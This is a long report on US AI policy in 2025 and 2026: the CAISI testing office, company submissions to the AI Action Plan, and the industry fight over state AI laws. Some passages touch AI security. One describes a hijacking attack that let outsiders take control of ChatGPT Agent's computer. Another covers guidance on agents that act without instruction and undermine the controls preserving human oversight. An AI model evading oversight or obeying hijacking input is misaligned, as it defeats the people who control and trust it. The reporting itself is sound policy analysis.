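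The political test was new and followed from the instruction to look for foreign influence. Its result is the hardest to interpret, because "four times as many" could describe a rare problem or a common one, depending on which narratives the testers chose. The whole evaluation served a competitive purpose as well as a technical one. CAISI had been told to assess the state of international competition, and Lutnick used the evaluation's publication to warn against relying on foreign AI. The results supported his policy, though this does not make the measurements wrong.

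Later in 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but behind the leading American ones.

### Work with American companies

CAISI treated American developers differently because it had agreements with them. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser and other programs for its user, and found two new security flaws. An outsider who combined them with a hijacking attack could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

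This work was useful, and arguably protected ordinary users more than a published score would have. But the public learned about it from the American developer, which had received a private warning and chose how to describe the result. CAISI itself announced the weaknesses of Chinese models, in a comparison with American rivals. There is a good reason for the difference, since a company is more likely to open its systems to testers who will let it repair a flaw before anyone hears of it. As a result, though, CAISI published a fuller account of foreign failures than of domestic ones.

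The agreement with Scale AI took 20 months to produce a public result. In October 2026 the company released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry, which is consistent with the 2025 mandate's inclusion of chemical weapons. Experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

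Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered about half of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These are a company's results for its own test, and a correct answer does not show that a novice could carry out the procedure in a laboratory. Scale has also kept the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, which makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

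### Which agreements survived?

OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their agreements through the change of government, although officials renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. The parties have not published the revised terms, so outsiders cannot compare them with the 2024 memoranda. Neither company had a legal duty to continue its agreement, but both had done so for almost two years.

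In May 2026 CAISI announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which would give it early access to their models. xAI's inclusion was the biggest change, because the company had been under no obligation to share test results since Biden's order was revoked. Meta, which had made the 2023 commitments, was not included.

The White House then told CAISI to take the announcement down while officials completed an executive order on AI and security, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times carried the Journal's article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Taking down the announcement did not itself cancel the agreements, and the article gives no sign that the companies withdrew. It shows that CAISI could not decide for itself what to tell the public about its partners.

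### Four leaders and a flat budget

No director has stayed long since Kelly. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April 2026 and lasted four days. The Hindustan Times text says the White House asked him to resign, and some officials attributed this to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, repeats that explanation as something "many believe". The administration has not confirmed it. If it is correct, the office could have trouble recruiting, because people with experience testing frontier models have often worked for the few companies that build them.

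Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns, resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director only two weeks after NIST announced his confirmation as its director (NIST, 2026). He still held both jobs in November. An acting director can keep tests running, but is in a weaker position to negotiate with large companies or defend the office inside the government.

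The office's budget has not grown with its workload. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a report of 8 November 2026 on the office's independence, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, equal to the ceiling Congress set for fiscal 2024. Since then, the office has taken on foreign models, more developers and autonomous agents. The British institute receives about eight times as much, which implies roughly $80 million a year. The comparison somewhat understates the American office's resources, because it can borrow specialists from the National Security Agency and other bodies. Even so, $10 million would be a small sum for one of the developers it tests.

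One of those developers, OpenAI, published a policy blueprint in June 2026 that called for CAISI to receive more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also praised the unit's testing. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it already worked with CAISI, and the alternative was greater control by security agencies that might be more willing to call a model risky and slow its release.

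### The halt in public reports

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. They did so a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities to other agencies. According to the Hindustan Times, CAISI was to stop publishing while officials put the order into effect, but would continue to evaluate models internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

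There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret. A detailed account of how a model attacks computer networks could help attackers, and it might expose unrepaired weaknesses. This case is much stronger for methods and details than for summary scores, and it is weak for subjects such as a Chinese model's political bias. CAISI's mandate was also explicitly for unclassified evaluations. As a civilian office, it could share what it learned, which a security agency is less likely to do, and outside researchers could then check and improve the tests.

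Members of both parties objected. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued, mainly on economic grounds, that good public research helps the American companies that build models and benchmarks. This appealed to the administration's own aims, since Lutnick had made helping industry the office's purpose.

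In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick about CAISI's lack of a permanent director and its failure to continue publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Officials had added the study of foreign influence to CAISI's mandate in 2025, so the publishing halt affected one of the administration's own priorities as well as work inherited from Biden.

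In House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. Her complaint covers the whole department rather than CAISI in particular, but it suggests that letters from individual members, especially those in the minority party, are a weak substitute for public reports.

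### The second renaming and the October guidance

The office received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. Trump had ordered executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST had retitled its main web page on AI by 30 September. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA's leaders pressed employees to make the change in the agency's communications and digital systems.

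Lutnick announced the first renaming together with a new list of tasks. The second followed from a rule about vocabulary, and no comparable list was published with it. The newer name is therefore weak evidence that the office's work has changed, even though "super intelligence" usually means something far more specific, a system that greatly exceeds human abilities.

The October guidance is better evidence. In it, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents misbehave during training or testing. Executive Gov reports that the guidance covers agents that act without instruction and undermine the controls meant to limit a task or preserve human oversight. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected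 activity, stop it, confirm they have contained it before agents resume work, and notify the government.

The guidance addresses a concern that safety researchers already had in 2023, that models might evade human control. Lutnick's statement had not mentioned this concern. The guidance treats it as a matter of incident response, the established practice of handling computer security breaches, and draws on NIST's existing documents in that field. The AI Action Plan had recommended this approach in July 2025. The administration avoided the language of AI safety, but it could accept one of the field's central concerns once real incidents had occurred and officials could describe them as security problems.

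The guidance only recommends that developers notify the government, so a developer that says nothing breaks no rule. This is weaker than the reporting duty in Biden's order, although it deals with a more specific kind of failure. The guidance also shows that the June instruction did not stop everything. The office was still publishing advice to developers, and a company was publishing a benchmark made with its help, but the government was no longer publishing its own assessments of how particular leading models performed. The Associated Press wrote in November that the office had stopped publishing its research, which was accurate for those assessments but too broad for its output as a whole.

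### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the office's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account leaves out which office it was and what the reporting involves, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. The account is credible because the former officials knew of the discussions and the arrangement fits the events of the summer, but its details remain uncertain.

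Critics see a loss of independence and fear that political appointees could alter or soften findings to suit technology companies, including findings on biological weapons. The report contains no example of this. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also criticized the administration's wider approach, saying that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside.

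Others think regular contact with the president's staff might bring CAISI more attention and money, since a small office several levels below the Commerce secretary is easy to ignore. The events of June partly support this view. CAISI lost influence then partly because officials elsewhere had better access to the president, and the section on AI threats in a national security memorandum published that month did not mention it. If CAISI had been in direct contact with the White House, it might have been harder to leave out.

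There is more evidence for the fear that the office will lose independence than for the view that it will gain standing. The office is part of NIST and has no founding statute to protect it, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. White House officials had already removed one of its directors, withdrawn one of its announcements and stopped its reports before anyone asked its staff to report informally. The new arrangement would make this control more routine. Greater standing would show in the office's resources and leadership, but in early November 2026 it still had $10 million a year and an acting director with another full-time job.

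## What did AI companies ask for in the 2025 AI Action Plan, and what did they get?

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 set out the administration's policy on issues from chip exports to power stations, and confirmed the testing role that Lutnick had given CAISI seven weeks earlier. The White House had asked companies and the public what the plan should contain before writing it. Several of the largest developers asked for protection from state AI laws, which the president could not fully grant without Congress. They got more of what they asked for on open models and infrastructure, and the two companies with testing agreements still had a federal testing office to work with.

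### The consultation

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy opened the consultation on 6 February 2025, two weeks after Trump ordered his advisers to write the plan. It asked which policies would sustain American AI dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, according to NITRD, the federal research programme that helped to run the consultation. This wording favoured companies that wanted less regulation, since they could answer the question directly, while groups that wanted more had to argue that their rules were necessary or served national security.

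Comments closed on 15 March, and the White House published 10,068 of them in April. IFP, a think tank that built a searchable database of the recommendations, counted 9,313 from individuals, or about 93%. Over 90% of these were extremely short and had little substance. The other 755 came from organisations. Just Security reported that these included companies, trade associations, and research centres such as the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

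The Action Plan was a statement of policy, so its drafters could adopt or ignore suggestions from the public and had no duty to reply. When a federal agency writes a regulation, by contrast, it must normally consider the public comments it receives.

### What the companies wanted

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper, compares the submissions of the main technology companies, investors and advocacy groups. In the submissions it quotes, the industry was fairly united on state laws but divided on almost everything else.

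Google asked for federal preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws, wherever state laws would affect frontier models. Meta also wanted preemption and warned that differing state laws would create an "unworkable regulatory environment". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argued that the federal government should take the lead because the market for models crosses state lines. It wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI, and it opposed new duties for developers based on unproven harms. Microsoft favoured risk-based rules for particular sectors, built on existing law, and Carvão and colleagues quote no request from it for preemption. Anthropic organised its submission around national security and economic investment, and had no separate heading for state laws.

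Anthropic made the most detailed requests about government testing. Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, whose staff were facing dismissal, and build on its agreements with companies. It reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had confirmed this. It had also found that DeepSeek's R1 model answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner's malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic wanted NIST to develop national security tests with the defence and intelligence agencies, and the government to have classified computers to run them on. It thought that if the evidence showed critical risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them.

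The other companies asked for less. Microsoft wanted the government to fund NIST properly. Google supported technical reports in which developers describe their own models without revealing trade secrets. Andreessen Horowitz objected to compliance rules based on "the math that an engineer uses", a description that would fit the computing threshold in Biden's order.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and restricted sales of advanced AI chips to countries outside the top tier. Anthropic wanted to tighten the rule. Buyers in second-tier countries could order almost 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would use this allowance. It also asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for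 sale to China. The H20 is weaker than the H100 for the first stage of training, but it is very good at generating text, and newer training methods require large amounts of generated text.

In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025) proposed keeping the three tiers but putting many more countries in the top one and removing the national limits on computing power. He treated the whole world outside China and its few allies as a potential market for American AI. Meta focused on opposing export controls on the weights of open models, which anyone can download and modify, and argued that such controls would help China. Carvão and colleagues group Microsoft with the supporters of export controls but quote no specific request, and they report no position from Google or Andreessen Horowitz.

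The remaining dispute was over open models. Meta described open source as the foundation of American leadership and wanted the government to use open models and promote them abroad. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, while Lehane wrote that the country needed both open and closed models. These positions matched each company's business. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, while Anthropic sold access to its models and kept the weights secret, so the restriction it proposed would have had little effect on its own business. Anthropic's security argument may still be right, but the request is weak evidence that the company was willing to sacrifice anything for safety.

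### OpenAI's proposed exchange

OpenAI made the most ambitious proposal on state laws. Companies would work voluntarily with a single federal office in the Commerce Department, possibly a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute. They would share what they knew about risks and new capabilities, and the office would coordinate tests and standards. In return, companies would receive protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. They would also get classified intelligence about threats, easier routes to government contracts, and protection for any information they shared.

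Lehane gave the example of California's SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI had opposed in 2024 and the state's governor had vetoed. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states by March 2025. He argued that state laws would give Chinese developers an advantage because they were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

There is a reasonable case for this exchange. A model is the same in every state, and fifty different sets of security tests would waste effort. The exchange might also have made federal testing more stable than in 2024, when a company could leave its agreement without penalty. Only participating companies would get the protection, so a company that left would presumably lose it.

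Participation was to be "purely voluntary", and Lehane did not specify how much access a company would have to provide to earn its protection. This was a weakness, because a developer could have escaped a binding state rule by joining a programme that required very little. In 2024 OpenAI had given the institute access in return for free expert testing and a national counterpart. In 2025 it asked for legal protection as well.

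The submission acknowledges in a footnote that preemption requires an act of Congress. The administration therefore could not provide the protection from state law by itself, but it could create the federal office, and it largely did so in June with CAISI's new mandate.

### How much weight can the Harvard study bear?

Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, and 14 from other companies, universities and advocacy groups. They also used a language model to label every submission, including those 45, with up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist (in favour of speed and deregulation), safety advocate or national security hawk.

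They found that companies, with the notable exception of Anthropic, largely did not advocate for safety. Companies agreed that America should lead in AI and that regulation should be light, but differed on method. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed, IBM and Microsoft stressed trust and documentation, and the venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. Advocacy groups mostly wanted enforceable rights, bias audits and ways for injured people to seek redress, which companies seldom raised.

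The finding about safety is better supported than the classification of the full set, because the researchers read the submissions of all 16 large companies themselves. However, they are not quite consistent about who counts as a safety advocate. Some passages include Intel, mainly because it recommended security features in hardware, which is a much looser sense of "safety".

The automated results need more caution. Two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, agreed on about 99% of the institution types but only about 85% of the worldviews. Even where they agreed, both could have made the same mistake. The researchers then changed the instructions and used only Gemini, which was cheaper, so the 85% figure applies to an earlier version of the method. They corrected a few errors by hand but report no general comparison with human judgements.

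The instructions may also have caused the labels to understate concern about safety. They told the model to label a comment as hawkish if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. The government had asked about that, so the model could have labelled a comment hawkish for presenting a safety proposal as a way to stay ahead of China. The second label reduces this problem but does not remove it.

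Another difficulty is that the civil society category is too broad to represent one point of view. It contains 9,318 of the 9,583 comments that the researchers kept, including those from individuals, universities, governments, trade associations, JPMorgan and PepsiCo. Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, whereas IFP considered more than 8,000 individual comments to have little substance. Many of the labels must therefore rest on a few lines of text. The paper also appeared in a series that does not require formal review.

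### What the plan contained

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, open models, research and AI adoption. The second covers infrastructure such as data centres, chip factories and the electricity grid. The third, on diplomacy and security, combines exports of American AI with controls on what rivals can buy. This pillar also contains the main recommendations on testing frontier models for national security risks.

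Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser, signed the plan. They described AI as a race that America had to win. They also said Trump had revoked Biden's order because it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a reason Trump had not given in January. They were objecting to the regulation that might have followed the reporting duty rather than to the duty itself.

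The White House wanted to keep federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules, but promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define "burdensome" or "prudent". The budget office was to work with agencies so that they would consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, and limit funding that those rules might make less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules obstructed its own work.

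These measures left every state law in force, as NYU's *White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) notes. It lists Colorado, Illinois, Texas and Utah among the states that had already regulated AI. Congress had just rejected a ten-year moratorium on such laws, and opponents said in Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) that the funding clause was the moratorium under another name. The two had a similar aim, but a state willing to lose some money could legally keep its law, which a moratorium would not have allowed. Texas and Utah had Republican governors, so strict use of the clause could have hurt the president's allies.

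The White House had revoked Biden's order, but its plan kept NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide that helps organisations identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Microsoft and IBM had endorsed the framework in their submissions. The plan called for NIST to remove from it references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A company that followed the new version would therefore have less prompting to look for social harms.

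### The safety work that survived

The plan kept much of the coalition's technical agenda, usually justifying it on national security grounds. CAISI was to work with developers and lead tests of whether frontier models posed cyber risks or could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan also called for better measurement methods, guidance for agencies that run their own evaluations, and meetings at least twice a year between agencies and outside researchers.

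The plan recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency lead a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Control means keeping an AI system within limits even if it behaves badly, and robustness means resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. Safety researchers had worked on all three for years. The White House justified the research by arguing that the armed forces cannot easily rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict.

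The plan's biosecurity section was the strictest. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The White House wanted a way to enforce this rather than rely on assurances from suppliers or laboratories. By contrast, the plan did not require AI developers to test their models or report the results.

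To deal with failures and attacks, the plan also recommended that the government's emergency procedures for cyber incidents cover AI systems, and that the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI security.

CAISI appears in more than a dozen of the plan's recommendations, yet its allocation stayed at $10 million a year. The plan was also not binding. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it that did bind agencies, as IAPP's *AI in every home* points out. They covered data centre permits, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the AI that the government buys. None covered testing models for dangerous capabilities, so the safety work began with weaker backing than the commercial parts of the plan.

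### Five requests and their results

| Request in March 2025 | Who made it | What the plan contained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Pressure through federal funding; a review by the Federal Communications Commission; no preemption | Partly met |
| A federal office that tests models with developers' cooperation | Anthropic, and OpenAI in a new form | CAISI as the lead tester, in partnership with developers | Met |
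| Stricter chip controls, including on the H20 | Anthropic | Better enforcement, location checks and controls on parts for chipmaking machines; nothing on the H20 | Partly met |
| Support for open models | Meta | Federal encouragement, with release decisions left to developers | Largely met |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI | No direct treatment of copyright | Not met in the plan |

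The last row understates OpenAI's success. *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* (Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues) reports that Trump, when presenting the plan, said an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every book or article. His remark gave OpenAI the president's support but did not change the law.

Anthropic had asked the administration to block exports of H20 chips to China. The White House wrote in the plan that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security, but it had recently reversed its policy and decided to allow those exports.

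### Did the submissions influence the plan?

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compares the topics of the public comments with those of the finished plan. It concludes that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gives less space to the effects of AI on people's lives, which individuals had written more about. The paper uses topic modelling, which finds words that tend to occur together. This method can show that a company and the White House discussed the same subject, but it is a poor guide to whether they wanted the same thing.

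A close match between a request and the plan would not prove that the request caused it, because the administration had announced many of its views before the companies wrote to it. Trump's January order made dominance the aim of AI policy, and Vance gave his Paris speech more than a month before the deadline for submissions. OpenAI quoted the order on the first page of its submission and Vance in the opening paragraph. In such cases, the government may have influenced the company.

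Some requests also came from more than one organisation. Anthropic wanted channels for sharing intelligence about threats, modelled on the centres that already serve critical infrastructure, and the investment firm True Ventures proposed such a centre for AI. The plan included one without attributing the idea to anyone. OpenAI had allowed the government to reuse its submission without attribution, so the lack of credit is not evidence that a submission had no influence.

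Research on other federal decisions is mixed on how much commenters influence the outcome. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that found businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules. It also cites large computational studies that found only weak links between what commenters requested and what the rules contained. In the paper's own set of 2,664 comments on AI policy, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after adjusting for comment length. This is evidence against the idea that companies dominate by flooding officials with technical material in public comments, but it does not cover private meetings.

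A request is a better test of a company's influence when it is specific and goes against what officials already intended. Anthropic's request on the H20 met both conditions, and it failed. The companies are most likely to have influenced the decision to keep the testing office, since its future was uncertain in March and both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the government to keep some version of it. But no public record shows that their submissions decided the matter, and officials had their own reason to keep an office that could examine Chinese models.

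### Reactions to the plan

Anthropic was pleased with most of the plan. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many recommendations reflected the company's submission, and praised the continued role for CAISI and the research on interpretability and control. Anthropic had two main criticisms: it wanted the administration to keep controls on the H20, and it wanted a national standard requiring leading developers to publish how they test for and manage catastrophic risks. It also continued to oppose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and argued that states should be free to act if the federal government did not.

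Other companies emphasised growth. In the endorsements collected by the American Presidency Project, the chip designer Arm welcomed plans to build data centres faster and promote exports. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, liked the aim of winning the AI race and the attention to AI's benefits.

Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, was more cautious in *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*. It saw the planned meetings on evaluations and standards as opportunities for wider participation, and argued that AI policy should involve the people it will affect. The plan gave researchers a place in technical discussions but no comparable role in deciding which risks mattered.

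The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, rejected the plan. Sarah Myers West, its co-executive director, said it "was written by and for tech billionaires", in AI Now Institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations*. AI Now was among the groups behind the People's AI Action Plan, a rival statement from labour, consumer and other advocacy organisations that objected to technology companies writing the rules. Karakanta and colleagues' results give some support to the complaint that the plan served companies more than the public. The claim that companies wrote it is harder to defend, because they disagreed about chips and open models, and they still lacked the protection from state laws that many of them wanted.

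## Did AI companies turn against regulation in 2025?

The fight over state AI laws began before the Action Plan and continued after it. Several large developers and their investors tried to stop states from regulating AI, first through Congress and then through election spending. OpenAI's public position changed most sharply. Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023 but opposed government approval of models two years later. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw "a notable shift in posture" among some industry leaders. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had already opposed a binding safety bill in California under Biden, and Anthropic moved towards stricter rules over the same period.

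Most of the companies said they wanted one federal rule instead of fifty state ones. This is a request for deregulation only if the federal rule would be weaker than the state rules or would not exist.

### Altman's request for licensing in 2023

Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He called for independent audits and an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". These proposals went well beyond anything the coalition later built, since Biden's order required reports but gave officials no power to stop a model.

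The industry was not united behind licensing even in 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists two other witnesses. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also favoured a new agency, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

Some reporters doubted that Altman wanted strict rules. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) described his testimony as a charm offensive in favour of "light-handed legislation". A licence that the government can withdraw is not light-handed, but Altman wanted to require one only above some level of capability, so the burden would have depended on where Congress set that level. If Congress had set it above the models then on sale, OpenAI could have supported licensing with little immediate effect on its business.

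OpenAI had already argued for lighter rules in Europe in 2022, according to documents that Time obtained from the European Commission (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June, and in September the company sent European officials a seven-page white paper on the draft AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk", a category with duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. It also sought exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions and job descriptions. Google and Microsoft had similarly lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that chose to use AI for a risky purpose, not on those that built general-purpose models.

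The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. The text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it put foundation models in a separate category with a shorter list of duties for their developers. OpenAI told Time that it had supported this category.

Altman may have been sincere in the Senate despite these documents. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months earlier, before it released ChatGPT, and could have changed its mind. But Altman was still criticising the AI Act in the month he testified, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning. Someone can sincerely want both strict rules for future systems and few duties on current products, though this combination was also the cheapest for OpenAI.

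### The vote that counted: SB 1047

The companies had to take positions on a specific bill when California's legislature considered SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote it to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold Biden's order used. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

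OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should make the rules for frontier models, because they concerned national security. Anthropic first asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and to let the state punish developers mainly after harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted several of its requests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the company did not formally endorse it. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said that California should probably pass the bill.

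Biden was still president and his executive order was still in force when the three companies opposed SB 1047, so their opposition cannot be a reaction to Trump's return. It may have been consistent with Altman's testimony, since he had asked for a federal licence and SB 1047 was a state law. But if OpenAI had opposed the bill for this reason, it would probably have asked for binding federal rules in its March 2025 submission on the Action Plan. It proposed a voluntary programme instead.

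### Altman's second testimony

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that, when senators asked how requiring government approval before models are released would affect the race with other countries, he said the requirement would be "disastrous". He found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulations. He asked instead for "one federal framework that is light touch", according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*.

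Altman's new position is hard to reconcile with his earlier request, because an agency that can refuse or withdraw a licence for a powerful model has a form of prior approval. He could have argued that he still supported licensing in principle, with a threshold that no current model had reached, but he did not present his position this way.

The 2023 hearing was about rules for AI, while the 2025 hearing, before the Senate Commerce Committee, was titled "Winning the AI Race". *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman barely mentioned AI safety, which had come up dozens of times in his 2023 comments. The subject of the hearing explains some of this difference, but not why he rejected a power he had once proposed.

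The committee's chairman, Republican senator Ted Cruz, was hostile even to modest forms of oversight. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that he attacked Biden's order for laying the groundwork for audits and risk assessments, and called guidance documents "something out of Orwell". Repeating the 2023 proposal would have irritated the chairman of a committee with power over technology policy. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy commentator quoted in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, also linked Altman's reversal to the change of president. The discussion had shifted from reining AI in under Biden to building more of it under Trump.

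According to Lima-Strong, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the heads of the chip company AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave also urged senators to take a hands-off approach. This was less of a change for them than for Altman, because none of them had called for licensing as prominently as he had.

### The ten-year moratorium

Within days of the hearing, House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. They put the moratorium into the president's tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May 2025. States could still have applied general laws, such as those on fraud, to AI as they did to other technology. Because the proposal contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, it was deregulatory, unlike a request for an equally strong national standard.

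Senate Republicans wanted to pass the bill through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with him to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on children and artists. She then abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

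The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it after his agreement with Blackburn collapsed, because it had become an obstacle to a bill that Republicans wanted to pass quickly. The vote shows that supporters could not hold a majority for this version, but it is weak evidence of how many senators favoured federal preemption in some form.

The Financial Times reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to adopt the moratorium. INCOMPAS, a trade association that represents several large technology companies, supported it openly. Google and Meta had also asked for preemption in their own names in March, so the reported lobbying would fit their stated views. Microsoft's submission had made no prominent request for preemption, so a company's own statements and its lobbyists'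 work need separate entries.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In the New York Times in June, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" and argued that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban on state action. He wanted Congress to pass a national transparency standard, which Anthropic requested again after the Action Plan, and he was willing to let it replace state laws. Like the other companies, he preferred national rules, but unlike them, he did not want states to lose their powers before a federal rule existed.

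### The campaign returns in the autumn

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump supported them and called for one federal standard. Members of both parties objected, and by early December the leaders had given up on using that bill.

On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider whether federal rules could displace state ones, and asked his advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI laws but leave states free to act on subjects such as child safety.

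The order went further than the Action Plan because it named a body to sue the states, but it could not repeal state laws. Courts would have to decide whether existing federal law already overrode them, which is hard to argue when Congress has passed no general law on AI. California and New York could still use SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the two state laws on frontier safety that the campaign most wanted to displace.

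The companies had asked for relief from state laws, and the administration was now trying to provide it without a vote in Congress. This route also spared each company from having to publicly defend a particular bill. The companies' own part in the campaign became more visible in elections.

### Lobbyists, executives and investors

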